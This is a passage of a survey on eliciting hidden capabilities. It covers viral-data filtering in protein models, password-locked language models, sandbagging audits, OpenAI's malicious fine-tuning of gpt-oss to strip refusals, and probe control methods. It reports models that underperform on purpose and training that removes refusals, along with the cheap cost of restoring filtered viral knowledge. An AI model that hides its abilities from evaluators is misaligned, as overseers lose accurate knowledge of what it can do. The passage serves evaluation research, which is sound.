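The two kinds of model also need different knowledge. A quiz question may depend on a fact that appears in only a few documents, and a model that was not trained on them cannot easily infer it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for such precise knowledge and poorly for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. Predicting the effect of a mutation depends partly on regularities that viruses share with other forms of life, and these remain in the training data after viruses are filtered out. This explanation is plausible,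 but neither study tested it.

The largest problem with the comparison is that Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2. They instead compared the fine-tuned Evo 2 with ESM-2, an unfiltered protein model, and it came close to ESM-2's score. But ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins, so its score is easy to match. Without an unfiltered Evo 2, nobody can tell how much ability the filter removed or how much of it fine-tuning restored.

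### Matched protein models

Maiwald and colleagues supplied the missing comparison for ESM-2 by training versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In the largest models, removing viral proteins lowered the rank correlation for viral mutations by 0.124 on average and left the scores for other proteins almost unchanged. The correlation fell more for measures of how well a virus functions than for protein stability, as one would expect if knowledge of folding carries over from other organisms.

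Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. From the smallest to the largest size, the viral score rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. *DETER* (2026), which studies ways to suppress knowledge during training, cites a similar finding by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford for language models. The loss also appeared inside the network, where a linear probe that predicts which parts of a protein touch each other was 2.8 percentage points less accurate on viral proteins in the largest filtered model. Low scores after filtering can therefore reflect a loss of knowledge as well as a failure to express it.

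Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, and its average correlation on a set of viral tests rose from 0.141 to 0.214. Since the fine-tuning data included no viral proteins, the model must have been applying more general knowledge. But an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning scored 0.091 higher, and that remaining gap is a better measure of what the filtering removed.

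Fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins closed the gap almost completely. The table shows how much compute this took, with the gap measured by how well the models predict hidden parts of viral proteins. The dollar figures assume $4 per GPU-hour.

| Parameters | Computing needed to match the unfiltered model (10¹⁸ operations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
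| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The cost rises steeply with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models, but almost anyone could afford it at these sizes. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data, and a single viral family accounted for most of the loss. They stress that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and that no one has established how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

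*Deep Ignorance* has also been challenged directly by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that how fast the *Deep Ignorance* models relearn the missing material depends on properties of the weights that are unrelated to how much information the filter removed. Slow recovery in one fine-tuning experiment is therefore weak evidence that every attempt would be slow.

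Filtering still makes a model less capable as released, and reversing it requires data, skill and some computing time. Because it takes so little computing, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting access to a narrow part of newly created pathogen data and leaving the vast majority of biological data open. It treats the Evo 2 results as early evidence that such data matter, since the model did poorly without them and improved once it had them. Maiwald and colleagues' results offer some support, because removing certain viral families mostly affected performance on those families, and the models did not readily make up the loss from others. But restricting new data does not remove the sequences that are already public, and those were enough to restore the filtered protein models.

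## Fine-tuning as a test of language models: password-locked models and gpt-oss

Wei and colleagues could measure how much fine-tuning raised Evo 2's score on viral proteins, but not how much of the model's ability remained hidden. Most attempts to extract a hidden ability have this problem, because nobody knows the model's true limit. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided it in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by testing fine-tuning on language models in which they had hidden an ability themselves. In 2025, before deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on a far larger scale, without knowing its true limit.

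### Measuring against a known answer

A password-locked model performs a task well when the prompt contains a certain phrase, the password, and much worse when it does not. The phrase gives no help with the task. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned such models without using the password and measured how much of the better performance came back. The result can be expressed as the share of the gap recovered:

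$$R = \frac{s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

where $s_{\text{locked}}$ is the score without the password, $s_{\text{password}}$ the score with it, and $s_{\text{tuned}}$ the score after fine-tuning, again without the password. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of programming problems when locked, 60% with the password and 55% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning has recovered 90% of the gap. With an ordinary model, the tester would see only the rise from 10% to 55%, and could not tell whether 55% was close to the model's limit or half of it.

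The experiment therefore calibrates the method, like checking a kitchen scale with a known weight. A method's failure to find an ability in another model is good evidence that the ability is missing only if the method reliably finds abilities that someone has hidden. Even then, the calibration applies only to cases that resemble the test.

Greenblatt and colleagues also define hidden capabilities. A model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets it to perform the task well, and the capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability. This definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out, so it is narrower than the sense in which Stable Diffusion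 has a hidden ability to estimate surface normals.

### How few demonstrations were enough

The main experiments covered four tasks and used open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned each locked model on demonstrations (problems paired with good answers), then tested it on different problems.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Source of demonstrations | Recovery |
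|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Close to the score with the password |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | Reference explanations | Well short of the score with the password |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 15,439 | Correct answers | Close to the score with the password |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a letter and harder to memorize. One letter out of four carries at most two bits of information, while a worked solution shows a competent answer from beginning to end.

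One solved problem cannot teach a network to program, so the ability must have been there already. But some of the improvement may have come from the disturbance of further training rather than from the good example. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the models on answers as poor as those they already gave without the password. Scores rose on two of the four tasks, but the gains were small compared with those from good demonstrations, so this effect explains little of the recovery.

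Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from a single area, such as one branch of mathematics or one level of difficulty, and tested them on the rest. In mathematics, this worked as well as training on a mixture of all areas. Training on programming also unlocked mathematics, and training on mathematics unlocked programming. Transfer between subjects of the multiple-choice exam was less consistent. The results were similar when each area had its own password, which is more surprising because a model could have kept the locks separate. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that giving correct answers in general is more prominent in the network than giving correct answers in a particular subject, such as biology.

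This matters for dangerous-capability evaluations because a tester may have good demonstrations for only the harmless part of a subject. If the pattern held for other models, training on the harmless part would reveal much of a model's ability in the rest of the subject.

### Where recovery failed

Fine-tuning worked much less well with poor demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what they scored with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations did not close the gap. The training rewards imitation, so a model that imitates well also copies the mistakes.

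Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that relying on these demonstrations weakens any conclusion about what Claude 3 could not do. The problem gets worse as models improve, because if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the best available expert, nobody can write a demonstration good enough to bring it all out.

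Correct demonstrations can also fail if they do not suit the model. When the task was to explain mistakes in programs, the reference explanations were valid, but the locked model probably could not imitate them closely. Its scores came much closer to those it achieved with the password when the demonstrations came from the strong model it had learned from. Someone testing an ordinary model would not have such demonstrations.

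When no good demonstrations exist but someone can recognize a good answer, a tester can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training reinforces its successes. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, and Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, repeating this 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model performed at the level of Pythia-1B, a small model that can hardly solve any of the problems. The method failed completely when the locked model produced random text.

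A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts gives the tester about six correct answers in the first round, which is enough to train on. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would probably give none in all 50 rounds, which total 32,000 attempts, even if it had a real hidden ability. A few mediocre demonstrations can help by raising the model's starting level until some attempts succeed. Greenblatt and colleagues often reached high scores in fewer steps by combining the two methods.

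They also worried that the locks might be shallow because they had hidden the abilities late in training. So they trained very small networks on a toy task, locking some from the start. The ones locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small.

A more serious limitation is that the hidden abilities in the main experiments were unusually easy to reach, because the models had practised performing each task well whenever the password appeared. Greenblatt and colleagues call such abilities "salient" and say that fine-tuning may need far more examples to bring out less salient ones. They consider their results more informative about deliberate underperformance than about a tester's ordinary failure to find the right prompt.

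### Later results with locked models

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) unlocked models without changing their weights or using labelled answers. They compared a model's activations when it answers well and when it underperforms, found the direction that separates the two, and set the activations along that direction to their value when the model answers well. On 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap, about the same as fine-tuning. Zora Che and colleagues recommend interventions on weights and activations, such as this one, as more conservative tests than prompting.

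The method needs examples of the model performing well. Le and colleagues got these by using the password, but a tester who had the password wouldn't need the method. When Le and colleagues obtained the examples without the password, the method recovered only about 28% of the gap. On a harder kind of lock, it recovered none of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

Fine-tuning does not always work on ordinary password locks either. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two locked versions of the open-weight model Mistral on a small number of correct demonstrations. LoRA brought one version to 39% accuracy and the other to 21%, while putting five solved examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%. Results also varied greatly between runs. Full fine-tuning of the first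 version averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points over five runs. These models answer multiple-choice questions, the one task on which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples, so the two sets of results may be compatible. But a tester who had fine-tuned once and tried nothing else could easily have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

The UK AI Security Institute, with FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested a related question in an auditing game (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team classified only one model correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to fine-tune the models. Yet fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both underperforming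 models, although the researchers established this for one of them only after the game.

The team still lost because honest models sometimes improved too, by 10 percentage points in one case, which looked like evidence of a hidden ability. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do does not need to explain why it improved. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that eliciting a model's full performance may be easier than detecting underperformance.

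Their results also show two limits of the calibration. One model underperformed on a single cybersecurity task, and training it on other tasks did not unlock that one. The transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues observed may therefore fail when a model underperforms selectively. On the same task, the password raised the score by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by 35. The share recovered was about 2.7, so fine-tuning had done more than undo the lock. Taylor and colleagues also caution that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform strategically.

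### Training gpt-oss for the worst case

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight language models. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its tests also had to cover what an attacker could turn such a model into.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss before it was released. They took a nearly finished version of the larger model and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. At $4 per GPU-hour,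 the price Maiwald and colleagues assumed for their protein models, a million dollars buys 250,000 hours. That is about 12% of the 2.1 million hours OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, and more than 10,000 times the number needed to restore the largest protein model.

In part of the training, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. It kept its general abilities. This training greatly raised scores on some tests. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fully trained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

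The rest of the training was meant to add skill. For biology, it covered web browsing, answering specialist questions and finding errors in laboratory procedures, where early experiments had shown the largest gap between the model and human experts. For cybersecurity, the model trained on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, with access to a terminal and a browser. Wallace and colleagues did not train for AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because they judged the model too far from the threshold for extra training to matter.

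### Comparison with o3 and other open models

OpenAI compared the trained model with o3, its own closed model, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Trained gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
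| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | No comparison |

The first row is uncertain because o3 is ahead on that test as well in the model card. Either way, the model is close to o3 in biology overall and slightly ahead of competing open models. It remained worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at exactly that weakness.

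Cybersecurity training improved gpt-oss very little. Its score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no model completed an attack from beginning to end in simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues explain that removing refusals and adding browsing, which produced most of the improvement in biology, did not help here because the model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its mistakes were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. They also tried fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points.

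OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data when training gpt-oss, but not when training its closed model o4-mini. After both were given the same training to stop refusing requests, they did about equally well on biology tests, so halving the data apparently had little effect. This doesn't contradict the success of *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the relevant documents.

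Wallace and colleagues admit that they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, and that they therefore underestimate what those models could do in the worst case. If equal treatment would have raised the rivals' scores, the release of gpt-oss added even less to what attackers already had than the comparison suggests. But the study also does not show how dangerous the available open-weight models were. DeepSeek R1 might have scored well above OpenAI's recorded result if it had received several million dollars' worth of extra training.

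### From the results to the release

OpenAI used the results to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the threshold in either area. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, and OpenAI concluded that it would not. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract of the later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* no longer mentions the decision and instead states their belief that the net new harm from the release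 is limited.

The first answer relies heavily on comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High and which outscored the trained model on most tests. But o3 was near the threshold. The evaluation organization METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, notes that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology evaluations, so its rating depended heavily on the fourth, the test of errors in published laboratory procedures. METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders therefore know that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how much better it would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold it.

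Outside review improved the elicitation. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI added training data that more closely resembled the crucial test, and it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from outside reviewers overall. But METR could only suggest changes that were feasible within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The study also excluded attackers with larger budgets than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights, which others could build on.

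Wallace and colleagues raise another problem with judging a release by what it adds. A developer can always show that its new model is only slightly better than the best one already available. If each developer in turn does this, open-weight models could reach the High level without any single release looking like a significant step. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

The work on password-locked models helps judge which gpt-oss results deserve the most trust. Fine-tuning has a good record of unlocking abilities that a model could already express in text, and removing refusals is close to that. The weak results on hacking challenges are also fairly convincing. The model already solved some of the challenges, so reinforcement learning had successes to build on, and demonstrations from a stronger model did not help either. A score of zero on the simulated networks is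 better evidence of how the model performed as tested than of its limit, because OpenAI did not train on those tasks. Reinforcement learning on them would have had almost nothing to reward, since no model succeeded unaided.

### Abilities that never had an output format

The locked models had all produced the kind of output the tester wanted, whether correct programs or correct answers, and would do so again if given the password. Stable Diffusion had never learned to turn a photograph into a map of surface directions, and there may be no prompt that makes it do so. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, it did not have the ability. Du and colleagues had to teach it the output code through training, and the LoRA matrices may have learned other things as well.

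Getting a model to use an ability in a new format can take little training. In one variation, Greenblatt and colleagues used a model that solved mathematics problems well in English with standard notation, but badly in Spanish with formulas typed in plain characters. A few examples were enough to get good solutions in the second form, even though the model had seen none during the locking. But it had surely seen Spanish and typed formulas in its original training. A colour code for distances in metres is much further from anything an image generator normally produces. Even for segmentation, Jadon and colleagues needed millions of samples to get FLUX.2 to use the requested colours.

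The number of examples is a poor basis for comparing the two fields. Du and colleagues needed 250 labelled pictures to get credible surface normals, while one demonstration often unlocked a language model. But a 512-by-512-pixel map gives the correct direction at more than 260,000 points, while a multiple-choice answer gives one letter. Measured by the information in the labels, the image generator needed far more than 250 times as much help.

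Good demonstrations are much easier to get for vision than for dangerous abilities in biology or hacking. A tester can produce accurate depth maps with specialist software or render them from synthetic scenes, regardless of what the generator can do. For the dangerous abilities, the output format is usually ordinary text, but experts have to provide the demonstrations, and there may be no expert good enough. A language model's failure after fine-tuning may therefore be due to poor examples, whereas an image generator's failure is more likely to be due to the way its output is encoded or to a real lack of ability.

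Image generators have no password that reveals their true limit, but a developer's training records can sometimes serve a similar purpose. For example, Qwen's developers report training on depth estimation. When their image editor scores poorly on depth, as it did for Liu and colleagues, that training is a reason to suspect a flaw in the test before a lack of ability in the model.

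## Whether tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

Greenblatt and colleagues knew what their locked models could do because they had hidden the ability themselves. Nobody knows this about Stable Diffusion, Nano Banana Pro or Evo 2. If one of them is good at measuring distances or ranking mutations after tuning, the tuning may have revealed an ability the model had already learned or taught it a new one.

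The suspicion is reasonable because a flexible enough readout can learn almost any task. Specialist software can estimate depth from a photograph's pixels alone. If a generator's activations preserve most of the photograph, a large network trained on enough labels could learn to estimate depth from them, even if the generator had learned nothing about distance. The 23-million-parameter depth reader for Veo 3 is open to this objection. Fine-tuning is even more open to it because it can train the whole model to act as the readout.

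Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts as well as reveal latent knowledge, even in the same training run. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training a language model to match terms for medical abnormalities with their identifier codes. By the tenth pass through the data, the model had finished learning the pairs it already had some latent knowledge of, but it was still learning other pairs through the twentieth.

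### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe learns labels that the model can't know. They used ELMo, a language network that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers, and trained probes to predict from those numbers which of 45 part-of-speech tags the word should have. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. Because these tags don't depend on grammar, the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

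| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags nearly as well, so its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. A tester could run the same check with pictures by giving each kind of object an arbitrary depth, such as 3 metres for every chair and 7 for every lamp. If a probe learned these depths well, its score on real depths might also come from recognizing objects and looking up a typical distance for each.

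*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as an answer to overly powerful probes, but each control detects only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which of a language model's internal states will lead to a successful patch. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still outperform this control.

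Control tasks are harder to interpret when the readout is itself a large pretrained model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe learned random tags with 74% accuracy, although the paper's other tests suggested it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, since the pretrained model may help memorize them. LoRA probably has the same problem. Using a copy of the model with random weights as the control avoids this, because the labels stay real and only the pretraining is missing.

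### Counting how much the probe must be told

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort behind a probe's accuracy. Suppose Alice has a set of inputs and their labels, Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends them in blocks. After each block, both fit the same probe to all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. The total cost is

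$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\ \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ the size of the first block and $B$ the number of blocks. The term $q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe, fitted to all the blocks before block $b$, gives to the correct label $y_j$ for the input $x_j$.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 labels of eight kinds. Without a probe, encoding each label takes 3 bits. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of one half after learning from 100 labels, each remaining label takes 1 bit, and the total is 300 + 900 = 1,200 bits. If the probe needed 800 labels to reach that point, the total would be 2,600 bits. Final accuracy could be the same, but the slower probe needed much more information from the labels.

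With a larger probe on ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, a fairly small gap, but sending the real tags took about 96,000 bits and sending the random ones took about 515,000. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but they still took more bits to send. Counting bits also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a separate test, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word layer, while the number of bits needed was about 192,000 for ELMo and 294,000 for the random version.

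Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply this idea to fine-tuning. They subtract the cost that would remain even with the finished model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of bits needed for label $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average for new examples after training. In the example with 1,000 labels, the trained probe still needs 1 bit per label, so subtracting 1,000 bits from each total leaves an excess of 200 bits for the fast learner and 1,600 for the slow one. A small excess for a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability, and a large excess suggests that tuning taught it, although there is no sharp boundary.

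Donoway and colleagues also expect that, as the training set grows, the excess per example will fall steadily if the ability was latent, but may rise at first if the model has to learn it. They report that teaching a language model multiplication reduced the information it needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100.

Learning an output format also takes bits, which can be mistaken for bits needed to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. This is difficult with an image generator, because the colours are both the format and the answer.

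The surface normal results of Du and colleagues allow a rough version of this analysis. With LoRA, 1,000 labels lowered Stable Diffusion's mean error to 22.2 degrees, close to its best result. A linear probe stayed at about 28 to 29 degrees even with 16,000 labels, so the LoRA matrices did something the probe couldn't do with that much data. They may have combined information from many layers, as Du and colleagues believe, or they may have computed some of the geometry themselves. Their small size limits how much they could have computed, since the smallest set has about 400,000 numbers, or 0.8 megabytes at 16 bits each. Stronger evidence against this second explanation is that the same training failed on a network with random weights.

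### What a limited reader can extract

An encrypted message contains its sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To anyone else it is useless. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue that information should be measured relative to a reader. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of predictors the reader can use, the usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is

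$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average cost per label, in bits, that any of these predictors can achieve, without $X$ in the first term and with it in the second.

Suppose a network describes each picture with two numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, and the label is whether they match. A linear classifier can only guess the label from these numbers. Its average log loss is 1 bit with or without them, so they give it no usable information. A classifier that can multiply the numbers recovers the full bit. If a later layer of the network multiplies them, a linear classifier can recover the full bit from that layer, even though the network has added no information about the picture.

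Whether Stable Diffusion "contains" depth therefore depends on the reader. A powerful reader's success proves little, because it might do nearly as well with the pixels alone. A useful measure is how much more depth information the same reader extracts from the trained model than from the pixels or an untrained network. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version of usable information, which can measure what one input adds for a reader that already has another.

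### Subtracting the control from Evo 2's scores

Wei and colleagues did something simpler with Evo 2. They fitted the same probes to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA that has the same number of layers and the same width. They report Evo 2's advantage as a percentage, from which the control's score follows. For viral mutations, Evo 2's probe scored 0.159, or 52.8% more than the control:

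$$\frac{0.159}{1.528} \approx 0.104, \qquad 0.159 - 0.104 = 0.055$$

| Prediction | Evo 2 | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of viral mutations | 0.159 | 0.104 | 0.055 |
| Virulence of influenza strains | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The virulence score of 0.46 was 77% higher than the control's, which puts the control at 0.46 / 1.77, or about 0.26. By this accounting, DNA pretraining contributed about a third of the mutation score and a little over 40% of the virulence score. A tester who reported only the first column of scores would credit Evo 2 with much of the performance that the labels and a text model can supply.

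Correlations aren't additive, however. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a linear prediction accounts for, which Xu and colleagues show is closely related to usable information for a linear reader. For virulence, the squares are about 0.21 and 0.07, so DNA pretraining accounts for two thirds of the total on that scale. The subtraction also ignores whether the two probes pick up the same signal. If they pick up different signals, the difference understates what Evo 2 adds to what the language model provides.

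Llama may be a poor control because it splits text into chunks of several letters, which could obscure a change to a single letter of DNA. An untrained copy of Evo 2 would keep the letters separate and might score higher than Llama. If so, DNA pretraining would explain less of Evo 2's advantage over Llama. Wei and colleagues do not report this control.

A control's score may not carry over to other data either. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on language models beat the best simple text method by 7 to 9 percentage points on ordinary test data, but by 20 to 24 points on examples designed to be deceptive.

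The virulence probe had far more numbers per strain than strains to learn from, so it could probably have fitted any labels, even random ones. Its score on new strains is better evidence, but some of that score may come from recognizing relatives of the training strains. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would test this by giving each group of close relatives a random virulence value. If the probe predicted these values for new members of a group, recognizing relatives could explain much of the 0.46. Wei and colleagues also report the best layer's score for each model, which may inflate both virulence scores.

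### How the cases compare

| Case | What the testers trained | Control | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in Stable Diffusion's own pictures | One small matrix per layer | Random weights gave twice the error | Whether the result extends to photographs |
| Surface normals from Stable Diffusion | LoRA, with as few as 250 labels | Random weights failed | How much LoRA worked out itself |
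| Depth from GenCeption | The network, on synthetic videos | Random weights barely improved | How much the tuning added |
| Viral mutations with Evo 2 | A linear probe on 5,600 measurements | A text model scored 0.104 against 0.159 | How an untrained Evo 2 would score |
| Depth and masks from Vision Banana | The generator, on an undisclosed amount of data | None reported | How much the tuning added, and what the original data contained |

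Controls with random weights rule out the idea that tuning taught everything, but they can't show that it taught nothing.

If a model can do a task after tuning on only a few labels, that is some evidence that it already had the ability. As Donoway and colleagues point out, a single example can be enough to identify which of many possible rules applies, provided the model already has the right rule among its candidates. This argument is weaker for image generators, because each of their labels contains far more information.

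Transfer is more convincing evidence that the ability was already there. After tuning on masks of furniture and cars, Stable Diffusion could outline other kinds of object, and it could not have learned the shape of a dog from those masks. It may have learned from them what counts as one object, but SimpleClick failed with the same masks, so the masks alone were not enough.

### Comparing Stable Diffusion with DINOv2

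Du and colleagues suggest that generators learn about scenes as a by-product of learning to generate images well. They also applied LoRA to DINOv2, which is trained to represent images and cannot generate them. On real photographs, DINOv2 had a lower mean error for surface normals than Stable Diffusion (19.7 degrees vs. 20.3) but a higher median error (13.7 degrees vs. 12.5). Its depth error was almost the same (0.209 vs. 0.205). DINOv2's maps had visible breaks, and it needed a new linear output layer because it has no image decoder.

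A network can therefore acquire this ability without learning to generate images. Both networks trained on huge numbers of photographs, and both had tasks that are easier for a network that picks up on surfaces and objects. A network has to pick up on them to predict noise well, and doing so also helps it recognize that two crops come from the same picture.

DINOv2 also weakens the argument from generator quality. The better versions of Stable Diffusion gave better surface normals, but version 1.5 was made by training version 1.2 further. More training on photographs could have improved both image generation and perception without one causing the other.

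Some evidence favours generators. After tuning on the furniture and car masks, Stable Diffusion outlined large everyday objects much better than DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2. But the two networks differ in design, size and training data. A fair test would train a generator and a non-generator of the same size on the same pictures with the same computing budget.

Generation clearly provides a way to output the answer as a picture, so a customer can ask an image generator for a depth map but can't ask DINOv2 for one. A company worried about hidden perceptual abilities should therefore test its other vision networks too, especially if it plans to publish the weights.

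### Undisclosed training data

If a developer keeps its training data secret, an ability that seems to have emerged from learning to generate images may have come from direct training. Qwen's developers disclosed that they had trained their image model on depth estimation, so its good depth scores aren't evidence that the ability emerged from image generation. Gabeur and colleagues say that Nano Banana Pro already had the representations that Vision Banana needed, but outsiders can't check whether Nano Banana Pro's original training included depth maps or masks.

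The problem also affects language models. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that gets a model to a given score, counting any prompt, examples or added weights as part of the program. After instruction training, two families of language models needed far shorter programs to reach high scores in mathematics. The training may have made existing knowledge easier to reach, but the data, which the developers had published, included the training problems for the mathematics benchmark. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the result, and they tested two more tasks to check. If the developers had kept the data private, the researchers might not have known about the overlap.

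If the training data are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the ability emerged or the developer taught it. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to finding out whether the tester taught it, because the developer can run the same tuning on a network with random weights without publishing any data. The source of the ability matters a great deal for predicting whether the next model will have it, or whether removing certain data would prevent it, though it may not matter for a safety decision about a finished model.

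### Whether the distinction matters when an attacker can fine-tune

An attacker who has a model's weights has little reason to care whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it, because the cost is the same either way. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that restoring the performance of their largest filtered protein model would cost $47 to $79. On this view, an evaluator should measure the cost of fine-tuning and doesn't need to settle whether the ability was already there.

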